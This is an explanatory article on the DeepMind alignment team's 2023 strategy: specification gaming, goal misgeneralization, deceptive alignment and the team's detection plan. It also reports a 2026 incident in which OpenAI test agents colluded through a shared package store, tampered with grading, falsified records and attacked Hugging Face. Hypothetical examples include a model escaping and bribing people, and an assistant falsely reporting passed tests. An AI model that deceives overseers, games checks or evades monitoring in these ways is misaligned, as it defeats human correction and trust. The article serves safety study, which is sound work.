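# The DeepMind alignment team's strategy and theory of change in 2023

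## The team, the documents and the basic ideas

In 2023 the alignment researchers at DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory in London, explained publicly how they hoped to make very capable AI systems safe. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. The researchers focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. They expected AI to approach that level without one sudden jump, though perhaps very fast. Their strategy was to steer training towards aligned models while people still had control, and to build tools that would show when a model was becoming dangerous. Their largest bets were scalable oversight (helping people judge AI outputs they could not judge well unaided), mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour through the algorithms inside it) and dangerous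 capability evaluations (testing whether a model could do serious harm if it tried or if someone directed it to).

### The groups and their leaders

Three groups at DeepMind did most of this work. Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment, Rohin Shah led Alignment, and Allan Dafoe led Strategy and Governance. When Irving and Shah advertised jobs on their teams in May 2022, they said that, roughly, Alignment would come up with approaches and Scalable Alignment would make them work at scale. Irving's group ran a few concentrated projects, mostly on large language models. It was trying to get capable systems to do what people want even when people have trouble telling what that is, for instance when an answer contains a factual error too subtle for the reader to catch.

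Shah's group was looser, with members who held quite different views of the alignment problem and ran many small projects at once. They often used conceptual arguments to judge whether a technique could plausibly scale. This is quicker than running large experiments but gives less useful empirical feedback. By March 2023 several members led their own areas of work: Mary Phuong on capability evaluations, Vladimir Mikulik on mechanistic interpretability, Tom Everitt on causal models of AI agents, and Victoria Krakovna on outreach to the rest of DeepMind. Dafoe's group shared the work on capability evaluations and also worked on institutions. People at DeepMind outside these three groups also did relevant work.

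A rule about new projects united the Alignment team. Each project had to come with a theory of change, the steps by which the work is supposed to lead to its intended outcome. Here the outcome was a lower risk of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The rule was meant to stop researchers from drifting into conceptual puzzles unconnected to the situations they were worried about.

### The two main documents

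Krakovna gave a talk on the strategy at a seminar of SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and on 7 March 2023 she and Shah posted the slides with a written summary. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), an index of the team's posts that Krakovna keeps under her forum name, lists the March post and eleven others, the earliest from May 2022. The March post came late in this run of longer, more technical pieces and is short because it condenses them.

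Krakovna noted in a disclaimer that the talk gave the alignment team's views, that DeepMind had not officially endorsed it, and that it was a work in progress and was not meant to be detailed or complete. Some readers still mistook the post, originally titled "DeepMind alignment team's strategy", for everything the team had thought, or wanted to say, about an alignment plan. Krakovna and Shah renamed it "Some high-level thoughts on the DeepMind alignment team's strategy" and explained that they had preferred to tell part of the story rather than none of it.

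"The views of the team" can refer to two different things. In August 2022 the team published a survey of its members' opinions on a well-known list of arguments that AGI would end in ruin, drawn up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. The March post also gave positions on these arguments, and Krakovna warned that they differed a bit from the survey results. The positions in the post were based on the team's plan, while the survey results showed what the average respondent thought.

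*Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), the other main document, is an interview of just over three hours, published on 9 June 2023 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on large global problems. Rob Wiblin and Shah recorded it in late March, the day after the Future of Life Institute released its open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, between the recording and publication, so Shah was describing DeepMind as it was before the merger.

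The interview goes much deeper than the post but has less authority. Wiblin told listeners at the start that he would spend less time on the basics and more on each guest's personal opinions, especially where these differ from other people's. Shah said that DeepMind was too large and varied for him to have a good picture of its mood. He introduced himself as the leader of "one of the two safety-focused teams", which leaves out Dafoe's group, and when Wiblin asked about agreements between laboratories, he deferred to that group because he did not know much about them. A claim that rests on the interview alone is therefore evidence of what Shah thought in March 2023, but only weak evidence of what his colleagues thought.

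Shah also gave his own version of a theory of change there. He said that for any action meant to reduce AI risk, there should be some concrete world, ideally one he could describe, in which that action makes the difference between doom and no doom. He used the podcast itself as an example. A brilliant machine learning researcher happens to listen, takes up alignment and has an idea which, combined with all the other techniques, leads the first laboratory that would have built a dangerous system to build a safe one instead. Shah called this story implausibly specific and its chance of happening extremely tiny, which he thought was fine for a small action. The test rules out little, since an inventive person can find such a world for almost any project. Shah partly addressed this by saying that one should want the best story available for a given amount of effort, although he was less keen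 on people trying hard to optimise for it.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

The team expected AGI to develop from the kind of system that existed in 2023, so the team's concerns are hard to understand without knowing how engineers build such systems.

Engineers start with a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, they feed the network enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. After enough repetitions, the network continues text very well. The result is called a foundation model because engineers can adapt it to many uses.

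A foundation model that has only been pretrained can be a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because questions on the internet often come in lists. Engineers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further, on far less data, to behave the way they want. The most important fine-tuning method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward behaviour more likely.

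In RLHF, the scores come indirectly from people. The language model writes answers to a range of requests, and human raters mark which are good and which are bad. People are too slow to rate as many answers as training requires, so the engineers use the ratings they have to train a second network, called the reward model. Given a request and an answer, it predicts how highly a person would rate that answer. The language model then produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the engineers adjust the language model's weights towards the kinds of answer that score well.

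Training thus pushes a model towards answers that the reward model predicts a person will rate highly, and either the reward model or the person can be wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers were training with human feedback to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look to the evaluator as if it were holding the object. A reward model can also make mistakes when it rates answers unlike those in its training data. Further feedback can correct such errors once somebody notices them.

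### Gaming the specification

The hovering hand is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective or feedback in a way the designers did not want. Krakovna and colleagues give the everyday example of a student who gets good marks for homework by copying another student's answers, when the marks were supposed to track learning.

Another of their examples is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking the blocks is fairly hard and turning the red one upside down is easy, so the arm flipped it over and collected the reward. The learning procedure worked well, but the specification was at fault. The specification is everything the designers set up to tell the system what to do, including the reward and the training environment.

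By 2020 Krakovna and her colleagues had collected around 60 such cases. They also gave a reason to expect the problem to grow as AI improves. If a specification is slightly off, a weak algorithm may never find the loophole and will end up with something close to what the designers meant, whereas a strong one may find an intricate solution far from what they meant. But people also want AI systems to be inventive. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, surprised human experts with a move that proved pivotal in a match against the champion Lee Sedol, and that isn't considered gaming. Krakovna and her colleagues placed such moves and the flipped block on one spectrum and admitted that they had no objective way to tell them apart.

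### Learning the wrong goal from correct feedback

Suppose the designers leave no loophole and every score is right. The system can still turn out badly. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, called the mechanism goal misgeneralization: in a new situation the system's abilities carry over but its goal does not carry over as intended, so it competently pursues the wrong thing. ("Goal" is shorthand here. A system has a goal in this sense if its behaviour keeps heading for the same result when circumstances change.)

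*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the research paper behind that article, includes an everyday example of an assistant that schedules meetings at restaurants. Throughout training, users who ask it to arrange a meeting with a friend are happy to meet in a restaurant. The raters correctly reward the assistant for arranging what the user wants, but it would have earned the same rewards if its goal were to get people into restaurants. Later, a user prefers to talk by video. An assistant with the restaurant goal is still good at checking calendars, booking tables and persuading people, and it uses those skills to get the user into a restaurant anyway, so it does more harm than a merely incompetent assistant would.

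*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats a standard laboratory example in which an agent playing a video game receives a reward if and only if it collects a coin. In training, the coin is at the end of the level, and the agent learns to go to the end of the level. When the coin is placed somewhere else, the agent still heads for the end of the level instead of the coin.

Shah thought the general argument behind this was one of the few conceptual arguments in the field strong enough to change one's mind. He explained to Wiblin and Harris that in reinforcement learning, the reward affects the network only through the adjustments that gradient descent makes to the weights. Suppose one reward rule gives points for touching the coin and another gives points for reaching the end of the level. If both would have given the same scores on every attempt the agent actually made,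 they would have led to the same adjustments, and so to the same finished network. So without some further argument, nobody can infer from the rule the designers wrote down which rule the network ended up following.

### Outer and inner alignment

Researchers often sort these problems into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means giving the system an objective that rewards what the designers want. Inner alignment means getting a model that pursues this objective in new situations as well as in training. The copied homework and the flipped block are failures of outer alignment, and the coin is a failure of inner alignment.

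The headings do not divide the cases cleanly, though they are handy and Krakovna and Shah used them in the March post. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can happen in the same system, when the designers specify the goal imperfectly and the model then generalizes badly from it. Experts also disagree about where to put particular cases. Reward tampering, in which an AI system seizes control of the computer holding its own reward signal, appears under specification gaming in Krakovna and colleagues, but *Superintelligent Agents* suggests that it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Shah himself had argued in a January 2023 post, two months before the strategy, that people who categorize failures as "outer" or "inner" are often confused. DeepMind's researchers did keep the underlying causes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety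 and Security* (2025), the company's later and much longer account of its safety work, which still lists specification gaming as one of two possible sources of misalignment.

In the interview, Shah used "misalignment" only for cases in which an AI system knowingly acts against its designers' wishes. In such cases, the designers would tell the system not to go ahead if they knew what it knows about its action, and the system knows this. A chatbot that gets a sum wrong because it cannot do arithmetic is not misaligned in this sense. Strictly, the robot arm with the Lego block is not misaligned either, since nobody supposes that it had any representation of what its designers wanted. The well-documented cases of specification gaming from 2020 therefore illustrate a cause of misalignment, but they are not small-scale examples of the misalignment Shah feared most.

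### Behaving well for the wrong reason

That is closer to deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned model behaves well during training so that its trainers do not correct it. Similarly, a new employee who plans to embezzle might build as good a record during probation as an honest colleague, so that his manager does not become suspicious and dismiss him before he has access to the accounts.

Shah made the same comparison with two AI systems. One tries to do what people want. The other has an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips (the field's stock example), and knows that people will switch it off if it seems deceptive. Both behave well in training and receive high scores. Gradient descent works from those scores, so it would not favour changing either system. Shah concluded only that one should not be confident of getting the first system rather than the second. The argument does not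 include an estimate of how often training would produce a deceptive system.

According to Shah, machine learning researchers who hear this often find it intriguing, can't point to a flaw, and go back to what they were doing. He wished they would take it further, but he had some sympathy with their reaction, because theorists have produced many clever arguments about neural networks that failed to predict experimental results. Researchers are usually right to ignore such arguments.

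Deceptive alignment requires situational awareness, which the coin-seeking agent does not need. A system with situational awareness has a coherent understanding of its own place in the world, including that it is an AI running on a computer and that people are training it. Krakovna and Shah wrote that they expected an AGI system to develop this understanding at some point. In the interview, Shah added that unless developers took fairly stringent measures to prevent it, such a system would eventually also understand how they were training it and which safety mechanisms they were applying.

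## How the team expected AI to go wrong

A robot arm that flips a block harms nobody, and several more things have to happen before a fault of that kind could lead to human extinction. Shah, Krakovna and their colleagues tried to spell out those steps. They read and sorted the scenarios that other researchers had published, and looked for one that their own group could agree on. Eight of them posted the result, "Clarifying AI X-risk" ("x-risk" means existential risk), on 1 November 2022.

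### From a technical fault to a catastrophe

The group classified each scenario by the fault that gives an AI system a bad goal and by how that goal leads to disaster. The fault could be specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or both. To tell them apart, the group defined good feedback as feedback that rewards exactly those outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. A failure counts as specification gaming if the training data contain bad feedback, and as goal misgeneralization otherwise. The group admitted that this rule is awkward, because a single wrong score among a huge number would turn a failure into specification gaming even if that score had made no difference to the result.

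This definition covers only what the system does, not why. If a system with hidden bad intentions gives a good answer to look trustworthy, rewarding that answer still counts as good feedback.

One route to disaster is misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI system with the wrong goal tries to gain power because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. In the other, people come to depend on many AI systems that they cannot easily switch off, and complicated interactions between these systems cause the disaster. The team expected many AI systems to exist in either case, but said that it had not analysed their interactions much.

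The group settled on a scenario that combined both faults with power-seeking, as five of the published scenarios did. The closest of these to the group's own was by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The group took the overlap as a sign that alignment researchers agree more than their disputes suggest. But some of that agreement comes from the choice of material, because the group covered popular writing about risks with a mainly technical source and set aside catastrophes caused by people's poor decisions about how to use AI.

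### Correct scores, wrong goal

The experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization* are the team's main evidence that correct feedback can leave a system with the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and their colleagues needed to define a goal without attributing desires to a network. They count a model as capable of a task if engineers could quickly tune it to do the task well, for instance with a better prompt. They call its behaviour consistent with a goal if it does well at the corresponding task without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then means that a model in a new setting is still capable of what its designers intended but behaves consistently with some other goal, which excludes models that simply lose the capability there.

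One of their agents moved through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres. It gained reward for each sphere it visited in the correct order and lost reward for each wrong one. The correct order changed at random between episodes. During training, a second bot that visited the spheres in the correct order was often present. The agent learned to follow this bot, although following itself earned no reward, and to remember the route after the bot dropped out.

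The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and kept losing reward, although it received its past rewards as an input and could in principle have used them to change course. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. This is a failure of ability, and it loses much less reward because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1.

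A simpler game, Monster Gridworld, shows how the length of training episodes affects what an agent learns. An agent on a grid gains a point for each apple and loses one when it collides with a monster. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough for it to encounter a grid without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

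So more varied training fixed the fault if someone knew which kind of variety would matter. The researchers thought this would be very hard to predict for a system deployed in the world, where many conditions that held throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or major war, might later change. They also designed many of their examples, though not the sphere-follower, to show the fault, and acknowledged that such examples give little information about how often it would occur.

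They ended with a story about where it could lead. A company trains a coding model on how programmers judge the changes it proposes, and the model ends up with the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button that accepts a change. For a long time, writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. Once the model understands that researchers are monitoring it and would shut it down, it waits until it can act unnoticed. Then it hacks into other computers, runs copies of itself there, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. The researchers called this story quite implausible as written, but they knew of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen.

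### Eight opinions on a list of 43 arguments

The team's survey on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of 43 arguments, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives some idea of how pessimistic all this made them. Eight members rated their agreement with each argument and added anonymous comments. Krakovna published the results as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

She acknowledged a flaw in the method. Respondents often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk, and many chose a middling rating such as "mostly agree" or "unclear". Separate scores for truth and importance would have been better. In addition, some respondents rated the original arguments while others rated one- or two-sentence summaries.

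With that caveat, they agreed with much of the list. They accepted that AI can surpass human ability, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over, and that an AI's abilities will extend beyond the tasks its designers had in mind. They also accepted that training a model on a precise objective does not by itself give the model that objective. Most of them agreed that corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, tends to conflict with planning towards a goal. Several added that engineers might be able to avoid building systems that plan so single-mindedly.

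The respondents disagreed most with Yudkowsky's claim that survival requires a "pivotal act", a drastic step by which the builders of one aligned AGI stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. They thought that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but that many people could end it over time, for instance through regulation and agreements between laboratories. One respondent called the pivotal act the wrong framing, since most of the world would support not building a dangerous AGI in the first place.

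The eight were split on whether the world could agree not to build AGI, and on whether an AI's abilities will generalize further than its alignment does. The second possibility is central to the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which it happens abruptly.

The March 2023 post took positions on several of these. It disagreed with Yudkowsky in saying that cooperation to avoid or slow down AGI is not impossible, and that the most powerful systems will be harder to understand but not fundamentally beyond understanding. It came closer to his view in accepting that abilities will "possibly" generalize further than alignment. The post kept the eight's answers on inner alignment, corrigibility and pivotal acts, where they had largely agreed with one another. These positions came from the plan, so the post's firmer tone is not evidence that the eight had resolved their disagreements by March.

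### The scenario, step by step

The post described the scenario the team considered most likely if an AI catastrophe happens. Krakovna and Shah said they were uncertain how likely that scenario was in absolute terms.

In the scenario, developers reach AGI by scaling up foundation models and fine-tuning them with RLHF, with only a few more fundamental innovations. Specification gaming and, to a somewhat greater extent, goal misgeneralization leave a model with a goal that nobody intended. The model is a consequentialist in the sense that it chooses actions by predicting their consequences. It doesn't have to be perfectly consistent or pursue the goal in every situation.

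Shah explained to Wiblin and Harris why such a model seeks power. Whatever its final goal, a flexible planner will usually do better at it by staying in operation (or making sure that a successor with roughly the same goal does), gathering resources, deceiving people whose wishes conflict with the goal, and overpowering them if they try to stop it. Shah considered this part of the argument solid and said it had stayed basically the same for as long as the field had existed. He was much less sure why an AI system would have a wrong goal to begin with, since that depends on how people build it.

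The team expected problems to arise mainly during RLHF. Some researchers worried that a model that had only been through pretraining could still be dangerous if it continued a text as a power-hungry dictator would have written it. Shah thought this was not that likely because he expected developers to fine-tune their models after pretraining. He would have been less sure if they had only scaled up text prediction. RLHF tends to make models more goal-directed. Its tasks also differ from text prediction, since somebody who wants an assistant to get a job done will rate it more highly if it plans ahead.

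Shah thought the planning would probably happen as a model wrote out its reasoning. A language model produces one token each time it runs, and he doubted that a single run would involve much pursuit of a goal. But each new token builds on all the text before it, so over a long stretch of reasoning the model can compare options and make plans. He called this "the most likely story for how goal-directed AI comes about". He expected developers to build personal assistants this way, so goal-directed AI could arise without anyone creating a scheming agent by accident. Some of the planning would also be in words that people could read, at least at first.

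Next, the team expected the bad goal to go unnoticed, because the pursuit of power leads to deceptive alignment and interpretability is too hard for people to find the goal by looking inside the model. Finally, the people in charge may not understand in time what is happening. The team feared an inadequate response to "warning shots", early signs that models were planning, understood their own situation or were deceiving their trainers.

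A commenter on the November 2022 post objected that its story had more steps than it needed. RLHF already rewards answers that fool the raters, the commenter argued, even if the AI doesn't seek power. If companies then hand large parts of the economy to systems with that habit, the outcome could be just as bad, and a story with fewer assumptions should be more probable. A co-author, speaking only personally, replied with odds of about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. The co-author added that including deception in the story also helps researchers, because if the AI "knows" that it is doing something its designers don't want, researchers can look for ways to get that knowledge out of it.

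### Two models with the same score

The step that people find hardest to believe is that training could produce a deceptive model and leave it alone. The notation of *Goal Misgeneralization* gives a compact form of Shah's comparison between an honest system and one that secretly wants to make paperclips. Let $f_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and let $s$ be the function that scores its outputs on the training data $D_{train}$. Write $\theta_1$ for the weights of the honest system and $\theta_2$ for those of the deceptive one. The two produce the same outputs in training, so

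$$s(f_{\theta_1}, D_{train}) = s(f_{\theta_2}, D_{train})$$

and this holds even if $s$ is flawless, because $s$ depends only on outputs.

When two networks score equally well, which one training produces depends on the random starting point and on inductive biases, the tendency of a given design and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others. Shah and his co-authors expected these biases to make one of the two much more likely in practice, but they didn't know which. In the 2022 survey, one respondent complained that Yudkowsky wrote as if training against interpretability tools would definitely produce the deceptive model, when the correct conclusion is that nobody knows.

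The argument also compares finished networks and leaves out how training would produce the deceptive one. Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so a network would normally have an unwanted goal before it understood its situation well enough to hide it. During that period, its trainers might see the goal in its behaviour and correct it. They would miss it if pursuing the goal also earned good scores, as collecting shields did in the first 25 steps of Monster Gridworld.

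### From "nobody knows" to "plausible but unlikely"

When Wiblin asked Shah for a probability in March 2023, Shah considered only the risk from misalignment, setting aside misuse and wider social risks. He said that positions of "more than 1% and less than 50%" all felt pretty justifiable, but he did not pick a number within that range. He said he had given more consistent figures in the past mainly because people asked so often that he had started repeating himself.

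Shah told Wiblin and Harris that human behavior gave him a little hope. As he remembered a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, medical students faced a multiple-choice exam in which they lost points for wrong answers, but guessing still raised their expected score. They cared a lot about their marks, yet wouldn't guess even after Alexander explained the arithmetic. Shah also noted that very few people try to take over the world to achieve their goals. He concluded that human-level intelligence does not automatically come with a relentless pursuit of useful means, though he was less sure about systems far beyond that level and did not think such an argument should change anyone's views much. In a later review of the survey, Krakovna likewise found the leading language models "surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of capability".

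Shah returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast as Google DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment. In the interview, recorded on 4 December 2025, he again stressed that the opinions were his alone. According to Wiblin's summary, Shah thought catastrophic misalignment was "plausible but unlikely". That is within the earlier range, so he may not have changed his mind. But he now had a sharper objection to the argument that flawed feedback will teach AI systems to deceive people and eventually to take over.

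Shah agreed that developers could easily teach deception by accident. But he expected them to train AI systems on tasks lasting perhaps a week, or a month at most. Such training rewards a high score at the end of the task, so by default he expected a system to cheat when it could within that time. Taking over the world only makes sense for a much longer-term goal. Shah granted that he had no argument to rule out deception carrying over from short tasks to long ones.

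The gridworld agent is some evidence for each half of this claim. It kept up a habit for 200 steps that had worked over 25 steps, but the habit was short-sighted.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Seven months later, agents at OpenAI did something much closer to the team's scenario than anything in a gridworld. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. Some exercises were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of those with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

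Two staff members from METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this channel between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

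Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any exercise. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. So they tried to replace the target software, falsify their own records and tamper with the grading. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to fool. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators assessed, agents had succeeded in displaying one command while running another, always on a small scale.

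As behaviour, this is specification gaming on a far larger scale than the flipped block, but its cause is less clear. Under the group's 2022 definition, a failure is specification gaming only if trainers rewarded bad outputs, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. OpenAI may have unknowingly rewarded cheating in earlier training. Or it may have scored everything correctly, and the agents' drive to finish exercises generalized badly to impossible ones. METR has since called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

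The agents were misaligned in Shah's strict sense. METR found that they joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. The LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, includes an excerpt about an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. The investigators knew this because the agents had written out their reasoning, where Shah had expected goal-directed planning to appear. This also somewhat supports the view that people can find out what a deceiving AI knows.

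The evidence for power-seeking is much weaker. The agents gathered allies, access and influence over the records, as a power-seeking system would. But they gathered them to pass a test, which fits Shah's prediction that systems would cheat to get a high score by the end of the task. The 2022 story about the coding model also begins with a break-in that serves an approval signal, but it goes on to illicit copies, stolen billions and bribery. METR's main findings include nothing of that kind.

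Two details fit Shah's prediction less well. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra wrote that some agents risked failing their own exercises so that the others could learn something, and that projects outlasted the agents that started them. An agent that cared only about its own score at the end of its run would have had no reason to behave this way.

Cotra, whose scenario the DeepMind group had found closest to its own in 2022, was one of the investigators. She gave her personal view that, compared with the cheating known from six months before, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company and draw newer models into it, until the company had handed them most of its work. Her forecast depends on agents acquiring aims that last well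 beyond a test, and she noted that the July agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. One commenter thought "rogue agency" was the wrong description for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task. Trying hard to complete a task explains the cheating well enough, but it doesn't explain why some agents put their own tasks at risk.

The team had also worried that people would fail to respond to warnings, but OpenAI did respond to this one. It gave outsiders access while its own inquiry was still running, invited them back twice, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and published its own report. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

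It is harder to say whether anyone understood the warning in time, which was the team's actual worry. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat, so the investigation can't be used to tell whether OpenAI missed a signal before July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and the investigators acknowledged being careful not to discourage companies from inviting them in future, though they stood by their conclusions. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy wanted the law to require investigations after sufficiently severe incidents, whether or not the company agrees. METR estimates that a full inquiry into causes could take weeks or months. Cotra expected that within six months agents would be able to set up a lasting hidden operation, and she was not sure there would be another warning as clear as this one.

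## The plan of March 2023

Krakovna's talk presented the plan as a map. Every point on it is a possible model, meaning one setting of a network's weights. The red areas contain highly competent, misaligned models that cause catastrophic harm, and the blue areas contain highly competent, aligned models that do not. Training starts in a grey area, and each adjustment of the weights moves the model a short way across the map. By default, the path ends in red. The team wanted to identify a key point on the path, such as one where deception earned a reward, and apply a technique there to turn the path towards blue.

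Nobody can draw this map for a real network. The phrase "by default" is also stronger than what Shah said elsewhere. Later that month he told Wiblin and Harris that he didn't know how hard it would be to build systems that don't knowingly act against their designers' wishes, and that nobody else had good reason to be confident either way. The map is best read as a picture of the case the plan is meant for, in which training is heading toward a bad outcome but people can still change its course.

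### One false claim about a test

To see what a key point might look like, suppose a company is training a coding assistant with RLHF. A user asks the assistant to write and test a program that sorts invoices. The assistant writes the program, runs no tests and reports that all tests passed. A rater in a hurry prefers this answer to one that admits the program is untested. The reward model learns this preference, and gradient descent makes the false report slightly more likely. After thousands of such ratings, the assistant has learned that claiming to have run tests earns reward whether or not the claim is true.

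The company could start by helping the rater. In scalable oversight, a second copy of the model might read the log and point out that no test ran. With process-based feedback, raters score an assistant's steps, not just its final answer, so an assistant that skips testing loses points even if its report sounds good.

Even if the raters always check the log, so that every rating is correct, the assistant may learn to be honest only when somebody can see a log. Work on goal misgeneralization would vary the training, for instance by adding tasks where the log seems to be missing but the developers have kept a copy. Red-teaming means searching for inputs that bring out bad behaviour, such as requests on which the testing software crashes. Developers can then train the assistant on those inputs.

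Other techniques only help people detect that something is wrong. Researchers could use interpretability tools to look for signs that the network represents "no test ran" while it writes the opposite. In cross-examination, they would ask the assistant in a separate conversation which tests it ran and what the tests printed, since invented answers may contradict the first report. A capability evaluation would measure how well the assistant can fool a careful reviewer. Researchers might also try to predict when that ability will jump. They can study such jumps in grokking, where a network abruptly starts to get new examples right long after memorising its training examples.

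In November 2022 four members of the team had proposed rules for acting on alarms, to prepare for a rapid increase in a model's abilities. They wanted the model to acquire good goals before situational awareness, because a model that comes to understand its situation while it has bad goals may become deceptive. Under the rules, developers restart the search for a model if they detect bad goals or early signs of deception, if the model understands its situation but has no clear goals, or if a jump in abilities is coming and the model isn't yet aligned. If the model has good goals but lacks situational awareness, they train it to understand its situation. The four acknowledged that the rules might cost too much for developers to follow in practice.

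### Components and enablers

Krakovna had been sorting alignment work into components and enablers since an overview of June 2022. The components were outer and inner alignment, which she described using three levels of specification: the ideal the designers have in mind, the design they implement, and the revealed objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Outer alignment fails when the design doesn't match the ideal, and inner alignment fails when the behaviour doesn't match the design. In the invoice case, outer alignment has already failed, because the designers wanted tested programs but in effect rewarded reports of tests.

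Enablers are research that makes it easier to get the components right. In 2022 Krakovna listed research on mechanistic interpretability, bad incentives (such as an incentive to avoid shutdown) and foundational questions such as what an agent is. By March 2023 the enablers had become a set of detectors. Capability evaluations, one of the three largest bets of 2023, did not appear in the 2022 overview.

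| Work in the March 2023 plan | Place in the plan | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, DeepMind's experimental chatbot | Component: outer alignment, through scalable oversight | Scalable Alignment |
| Process-based feedback | Component: outer alignment | Scalable Alignment |
| Red-teaming | Component: inner alignment | Scalable Alignment |
| Goal misgeneralization | Component: inner alignment | Alignment |
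| Mechanistic interpretability | Enabler: detecting misaligned reasoning | Alignment |
| Capability evaluations | Enabler: detecting changes in capability | Alignment; Strategy and Governance |
| Causal models of agents | Enabler: detecting goal-directedness | Alignment |
| Outreach inside DeepMind and work with institutions | Closest to an enabler | Alignment; Strategy and Governance |

Krakovna and Shah also named debate (a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge), cross-examination and predicting sudden transitions, but listed no separate projects for them. Shah told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind was building up to proposals like debate, and that he and his colleagues were working on a project on grokking.

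The plan has no separate heading for outreach, but outreach works like an enabler, because a component helps only if the people who train the largest models use it. Shah thought it reasonably plausible that a laboratory would choose a worse and more expensive technique than the right experts would have recommended. He expected most of his impact to come from advising a laboratory, probably DeepMind.

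One commenter liked the plan but found parts of it vague, writing that "Mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounded more like a problem statement than a piece of research. The complaint is fair, since the March post went no further than what Krakovna had said in June 2022. She had named two possible mitigations, more varied training data and a system that keeps track of every goal consistent with its training. She had also said that it is hard to vary everything relevant and unclear how to combine the different goals.

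### How to tell whether a system has a goal

Members of the team had a definition that made detecting goal-directedness a less vague aim. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defined an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

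Their simplest case is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability $p = 0.75$ it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. Now an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, so that $q = 0.1$, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after cheese starts going left. It also changes direction if the cheese stays where it was and the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually lands on the wrong side. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do just as well at first, but it would go on turning right.

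The real mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, so the experimenter must find out which one it cares about. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it has no reason to respond to the ice. But it still responds to changes in how it can get cheese, even though the cheese leads to nothing further in this small world, so the cheese is what it cares about. Kenton and colleagues turned this test into an algorithm and proved that it correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally.

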